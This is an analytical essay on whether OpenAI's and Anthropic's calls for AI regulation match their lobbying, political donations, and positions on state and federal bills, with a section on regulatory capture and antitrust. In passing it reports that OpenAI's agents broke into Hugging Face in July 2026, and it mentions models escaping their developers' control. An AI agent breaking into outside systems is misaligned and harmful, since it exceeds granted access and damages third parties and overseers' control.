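The White House Accord creates no legal duties, so signing it does not show that a company wants any. Executives who say they can't slow down alone because they are in a race need a law that also covers their rivals. If they mean it, they should support reasonable bills that would create one. Legislators in Europe, California, New York, Illinois and Washington have considered many such bills since 2022.

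### Altman from 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. The report drew on documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests.

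The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they worried that general-purpose systems would fall into this class. That September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked the officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and hiring. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, a change OpenAI supported.

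These documents are weaker evidence of double-dealing than they first appear. The white paper predates both ChatGPT and Altman's testimony, and someone can support licensing the most powerful systems while opposing a classification that would have covered GPT-3. OpenAI's failure to offer an alternative is harder to excuse. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the June meeting the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe in the same month as his Senate testimony, though he soon withdrew the threat. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, while Meta refused.

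By then Altman had abandoned his proposal for licensing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

OpenAI changed its position again on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and reports of serious incidents. He also asked governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

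OpenAI's September proposal did not repeat its 2023 call for licensing. A company can consistently want compulsory tests and object to needing permission for each release, so Altman's 2025 testimony is compatible with the proposal, though it contradicts what he told the Senate in 2023.

Changed facts only partly explain the first reversal. AI models were more capable in 2025 than in 2023, which if anything strengthened the case for a licence. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. Because a licence would have delayed only American companies, Altman had reason to think it would now hurt the United States more than it would have in 2023. He also had a reason to stop asking for a licence whatever he thought of it, because Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

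OpenAI has a better explanation for the second change. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some state bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", and by then OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. An earlier post supports this account. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, posted on 15 July, Lehane (2026) warned of "policy creep" and "chaos at the state level". OpenAI disclosed the break-in about a week later. Eight weeks after that post, he wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar".

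However, the change was smaller than the reversal described in NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, which presents OpenAI as a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a federal framework on 3 June, and the July post already said that frontier developers should face audits and have to report incidents. The main changes over the summer were in OpenAI's urgency and its attitude to the states. The incident could have caused these changes, but so could public anger and the company's plans for a stock market listing.

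The June blueprint also left a lot undecided. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on the proposal, points out that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. The blueprint also leaves the tests to a federal centre, which would develop them later with the companies it would evaluate.

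### Four state bills

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American test of whether the companies would accept binding rules on catastrophic risk. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

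Anthropic asked Wiener for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. After he accepted several of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, said that California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed the bill, which required much less than the licence its chief executive, Altman, had requested 15 months earlier. Kwon's preference for a federal rule matched Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing one.

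In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Both companies were less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic took no official position while the bill was before the legislature, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad. The two companies welcomed it in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

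Lehane later wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is generous, since its support came when the bills were no longer in doubt. The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 had also already passed the legislature. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the endorsement. According to NDTV, OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four. Late support has some value, because legislators in other states can cite it, but support is much better evidence that a company wants a law when it comes early enough to change the vote. OpenAI gave that kind of support when it backed independent audits in a bill still under consideration in Massachusetts.

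The two laws Newsom signed that day also require little of frontier companies. SB 813 sets up a way to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that it does not oblige developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and the duty to use registered ones starts in 2029. The other two bills dealt with chatbots for children and with screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a biological weapon.

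In Illinois, OpenAI did support a bill while legislators were still considering it, but that bill, SB 3444, would have reduced its legal exposure. It would have protected frontier developers from liability if a model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI argued that the bill would help move the states towards a consistent national standard. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the hardest part of its record to reconcile with its warnings, because it thinks its product could cause mass deaths and was asking not to be liable for them in most cases. OpenAI also supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, and Lehane praised the state for requiring independent verification of what developers disclose.

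### The federal bills

By September 2026, proposals in Congress ranged from a compulsory off switch for advanced AI systems to a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The most developed proposal on catastrophic risk was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

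Lehane called Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worth supporting. In September he said he expected to support legislation that raised safety standards, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he did not name a federal bill.

Anthropic wrote one. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that on 16 October the company confirmed it was circulating a draft, which Politico had published that day. The draft would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could also block a dangerous model, but only under narrow conditions, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out:

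- The model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that break free of their developers would count as sources of this risk.
- Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

People who usually side with Anthropic were among the harshest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court, because losing control of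 AI could be irreversible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but also weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and that courts should prevent abuse of such a large power. He pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, and that companies would have to report when a model broke out and gained access to outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the July break-in. But the break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so to block the model, the government would have had to persuade a judge that far greater damage was likely to follow.

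Anthropic also had a direct interest in the limits it was proposing on the government's power to suspend models. In June, Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and it lost sales as a result. Baker Botts reads the draft as barring every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. Whether the draft would have protected Anthropic from another such suspension depends on which reading is right.

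The draft also raised the issue of preemption, where a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Four months later, its draft overrode some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are compatible only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, and many of Anthropic's allies thought it did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Cimino had promised to revise the preemption wording so that states would keep an important role. The FRONTIER Act, which the critics preferred, also overrode state laws at that point, but it gave the public more in return.

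| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public calls | Licences in 2023, mandatory national rules in 2026 | Mandatory safety testing and a slower pace in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the "high risk" class; signed the code of practice | Signed the code of practice |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Asked for other rules to count as compliance; claimed support later | Endorsed it before it passed |
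| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed it once signed | Had concerns, then welcomed it once signed |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Supported it | Opposed it |
| State laws in general, 2026 | Wanted them to match; backed four California bills after they passed | Wanted states to keep full authority until there is a strong federal law |
| Federal law, autumn 2026 | Called for one; had praised an early draft of the FRONTIER Act | Circulated a weaker draft that overrode some state laws |

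Anthropic's actions have matched its words better than OpenAI's have, mostly because of what each company did on SB 53 and SB 3444. Anthropic's most recent action matches its words least, and it concerns the federal law that would matter most.

### The money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave $50 million. By October the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. So OpenAI was asking governments to decide when development should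 slow or stop while its president's money was helping candidates who oppose restrictions.

Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported in early July that the first gift could pay only for policy education. Anthropic gave a second $20 million later that month. A gift restricted in this way still frees a group's other money for campaigning.

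The two groups took opposite sides over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting him, while Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost. OpenAI says it supported his law, yet its president helped fund the campaign against him. Anthropic has a milder problem in that it sent Congress a bill that included some preemption while funding a group that fights preemption.

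Meta put $65 million into politics for the midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz reproduces. That left $40 million, the same amount as Anthropic's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry. The total shows how much the industry cares about these elections, but not what it wants, because it includes money from both Anthropic and the people funding Leading the Future.

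Federal lobbying costs far less. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) cites their filings for the third quarter, when OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million. Their nine-month totals were about $3.8 million for OpenAI and $5.6 million for Anthropic. The Brockmans' single donation was nearly seven times OpenAI's total.

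Both companies still spend little on lobbying compared with the older technology firms. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and nearly $6 million in the second. But the two companies' spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The figures in the three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia reports under tax law and the other two under the lobbying statute.

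Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million shows that this is an exaggeration. Lobbying totals don't show whether a company supported regulation, because it can pay the same lobbyist to strengthen a bill or to weaken it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings list the topics they lobbied on, but not what their lobbyists asked for. OpenAI's topics included cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic's included export controls and a bill to make data centres bear electricity costs that households now pay.

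### What the companies' replies cover

OpenAI answers the criticism of Brockman by saying that he and his wife gave the money in a personal capacity. This reply covers only the $25 million, and Brockman's role at OpenAI weakens it. He signed the White House Accord on the company's behalf, so legislators can reasonably take his political spending as a sign of what its leadership wants. Lehane was also involved in setting up Leading the Future, according to a Common Dreams opinion article by Guardrails, a campaign group that opposes it. If that is right, OpenAI's link to Leading the Future goes beyond one couple's money. In Brockman's favour, the New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. He had also written in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Anthropic cannot describe its donations as personal, because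 it made them as a company.

A company can also say that it opposes a bad bill but would support a good one. This argument applies to most of the European documents, since even a strong supporter of licences could think GPT-3 did not belong in the high-risk class. It also applies to Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, because Anthropic said what it wanted changed and then became more favourable to the bill. It only partly defends OpenAI's position on SB 1047, because Kwon objected to any state rule of that kind. It does not apply to SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. The argument also becomes less convincing if a company keeps rejecting bills without naming one it would accept. OpenAI had few such examples to offer in 2024, but it can now point to a blueprint and several state laws.

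One defense of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and both companies' interest in preemption is that one federal rule may be better than fifty state rules. This argument has some merit, because a model trained in California can do damage in every state, and only the federal government has the classified information needed to test for some dangers. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate doesn't measure effects on safety.

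But conflicting rules are a much smaller problem for frontier safety than those counts suggest. Lehane himself wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on the core elements of their laws. A company that can comply with one of the three should not find the others very difficult.

The argument also works only if there is a federal rule. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without a federal safety law to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard and let states keep more protective laws. Companies that mainly want uniform rules will dislike this change because states could still go further, but it should suit those that mainly want strong rules. Lehane had already written in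 September that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

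## Would the proposed rules protect the companies that propose them?

A company can sincerely support a law and still gain from it, because the law may burden its competitors more. This worry underlies the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Andrew Ferguson raised this worry in September 2026. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

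### How a rule can help the firms it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries with political influence rarely use it to get cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. An industry gains more from a rule that keeps new firms out. When he wrote, the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938. An industry can also get the state to restrict substitutes for its product. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

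Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A critique in ProMarket calls this an overclaim, and "as a rule" is hard to defend. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which readers now associate with his article. Stigler also thought that regulation gave small firms more influence than they had in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got only 3.8%. Large firms that ask for regulation may therefore not get the version they wanted.

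A firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then have to charge higher prices, shrink or close, and the firm gains customers or raises its own prices. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed this in 1983 and named the strategy "raising rivals' costs."

Paperwork and audits can protect large companies because they cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. If the small company closed and the large one picked up half its business, the large one would gain $10 million in revenue, twice what it paid to comply. These figures are invented, but other industries have shown the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*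 (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies cope with the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules may still protect the public.

Self-interested firms rarely win such rules alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle gave the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because their legal competitors have to close. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and frontier companies are the bootleggers.

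The comparison is less damaging than people who use it tend to assume. A bootlegger's profit doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about drink, and the R Street Institute notes that such alliances need not be cynical. An AI executive can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, fearing a catastrophe while owning shares in a company the rule would help. But bootleggers would drop their support if the police enforced the law against them too. One way to tell the two motives apart is therefore to ask whether supporters would still want the rule if it gave them no advantage.

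### What research on AI lobbying has found

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) expects regulatory capture in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical that companies will use rules to shut out competitors. It argues that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It also argues that lawyers, universities, health care providers and others whose work AI threatens might try to sway a central regulator too.

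*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the lobbying, draws on 17 anonymous interviews held in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. Companies can set the agenda by promoting their own practices as the model for regulation, and some experts feared that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have this effect. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their systems in 9. The status of technology executives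 and influence over the media each came up in 7.

Most of these experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and those who worried about capture mainly feared that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so they were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. That reason no longer holds, now that investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. The other said that regulatory barriers were an idea that "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This argument still holds, since a compliance bill of $5 million is only half a percent of the cost of such a run. The cost would matter much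 more to a developer of small, cheap models if the rule covered those too.

Later research also finds more lobbying against rules than for them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture, which companies and officials most often justified by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. They did not try to measure how often the tactics worked. That argument is also not always a sign of capture, because some regulation does stifle innovation.

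In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that companies gain control by giving regulators more technical information than anyone else. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Written comments alone therefore do not seem to give companies control over what regulators know. The study does not cover private meetings, which the experts interviewed in 2024 thought mattered more.

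So the capture that researchers have documented is mostly lobbying for weaker rules. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for mass deaths fits this pattern better than the theory that companies want rules that keep competitors out. But most of this evidence predates September 2026, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of three rival companies publicly agreed.

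### The accusers

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Eleven months later Donald Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why industry leaders wanted regulation that would, if strongly implemented, "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). The two complaints cannot both be true of the same rule, because a rule that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them.

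The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues more broadly that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", and that a joint slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. It compares AI companies to the American railways, which lobbied to make publishing freight rates compulsory so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the others. Letting evaluators into every AI company, it argues, would make cheating on a slowdown equally hard.

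This describes a cartel well, but an honest safety agreement would also need inspections, because the companies in the race models above could trust each other to go slow only if they could check on each other. The presence of inspections therefore doesn't show whether an agreement is a cartel. Cartels and safety agreements differ in what they inspect, since evaluators who check whether a model escapes its controls don't need to see prices or customer lists.

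The magazine also suspects that the real targets are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They are often much cheaper than the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Defenders of open weights say these models can also improve security. The American Conservative reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's cybersecurity restrictions, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. This is a benefit, but attackers can use the same model, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

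In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that he wants only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, since the government would make everyone adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. An expert in the 2024 study had described the same tactic, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, spends little more itself and forces its competitors "to be operating at that level".

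That is also how the race to the top is supposed to work. If Anthropic's practices are good, the public gains when a law makes rivals adopt them, whether or not Anthropic also benefits. But lawmakers might require only what the company already does. Anthropic has a reason to oppose anything stricter, and its own draft bill was weaker than the one already before Congress.

Karpf's strongest objection concerns the embedded evaluators. He asks who would pay them, and how much. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He adds that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

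The American Conservative raises a similar concern about METR, one of the evaluators. It writes that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture has far more to lose by offending Anthropic than METR does.

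METR's published work is some evidence against the charge of dependence. In October it called Anthropic's main safety argument far from adequate, which an evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to write. But METR could make that assessment only because Anthropic gave it access, which the company can withdraw. A law could solve this by guaranteeing evaluators access and funding them through a levy on all frontier companies, so that no company chose or paid its own evaluator. Without such a law, embedded evaluators could give established companies a seal of approval that newcomers would struggle to get.

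The companies' accusers have interests too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest of several attempts by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape the rules. He may be right, but his company competes with those incumbents. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture for this reason. Their examples included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders now help fund Leading the Future.

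### Who has to comply with SB 53?

California's SB 53 is a good test of these accusations because Anthropic endorsed it before it passed and it specifies which companies must do what. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and sorts developers by that number and by revenue.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
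|---|---|
| Has trained no model above 10^26 operations | None |
| Has trained one, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Has trained one, with annual revenue above $500 million | All of these, and publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement, and report regularly to the state on risks from models used internally |

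Most start-ups fall in the first row. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties. A company that makes modest changes to an open-weight frontier model seems to have none either, because the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used. A small developer that does train a frontier model has to publish little more than its contact details, the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue limit, so a large company cannot avoid the full duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

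The costs are therefore low for small companies, where high costs would do the most damage to competition. Even if the full duties cost $5 million a year, as in the invented example, that would be less than 1% of the revenue of any company subject to them. Sacks's complaint that state rules damage start-ups does not apply to this law. It may apply to others, since states have passed many AI laws unrelated to catastrophic risk.

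SB 53 favours companies that already had safety frameworks. The legislature noted that the major developers had adopted them voluntarily and that others reported less consistently. Complying therefore costs Anthropic little, and costs a large competitor with poor documentation more. This could be a case of raising rivals' costs, but the rivals are among the richest companies in the world.

As chips improve, a fixed computing threshold will also begin to cover companies nowhere near the frontier, because they will be able to afford 10^26 operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still describe companies at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, so start-ups will depend on legislators to make them. The legislature also warned that smaller developers' models might one day pose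 catastrophic risks. If they did, exempting small companies would protect competition but reduce safety.

SB 53 allows companies to release the weights of frontier models, because the framework it requires has to cover the protection of unreleased weights only. Developers of open-weight models must publish the same reports as other developers, since the law's definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy or modify it. A duty to monitor every user or to withdraw a dangerous model would effectively ban open weights, because closed companies could comply but a developer whose model was already on thousands of private computers could not. Whether such a duty was justified would depend on how much harm the particular model could do.

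According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Dropping the audits relieved companies of a costly obligation and removed a public check on what they report. If the companies' influence shaped SB 53, it is more visible in this change than in any barrier to newcomers.

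### The antitrust waiver

The cartel charge is stronger when competitors agree on how fast to develop AI. Antitrust (competition) law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a promise to develop AI more slowly can look like such an agreement. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

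Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite the July letter from frontier company employees as an early step toward it. They argue that a slower pace would give subscribers less for their money.

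The plaintiffs argue in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept a similar claim that competition itself was the danger. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

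The lawsuit's weak point is its evidence of an agreement. Four executives said publicly that they liked a proposal, which falls short of a commitment to slow down by a certain amount. Anthropic's delay in November was unilateral, which the plaintiffs say they accept. Still, the case helps explain why the companies do not simply sign a pacing agreement. Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that competition authorities or private plaintiffs could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

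Competition specialists had discussed the problem before Amodei raised it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, but that companies might avoid them for fear of antitrust scrutiny. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress create safe harbours, or that antitrust agencies promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against its effects on competition instead of automatically condemning it.

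Most of the officials and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* in 2026 thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver. Chris Lehane said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one.

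The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it would be better for the government to regulate AI directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted the answers anonymously without saying how many it received, so they are only a collection of informed opinions.

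These experts agree more about whether companies can discuss safety than about whether they can coordinate their speed. Under a 2014 government statement, companies can share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which is what pacing means. Amodei's request for a waiver is therefore open to an objection. He probably doesn't need a waiver for conversations about safety alone, and a waiver that let competitors agree how fast to go would not be narrow.

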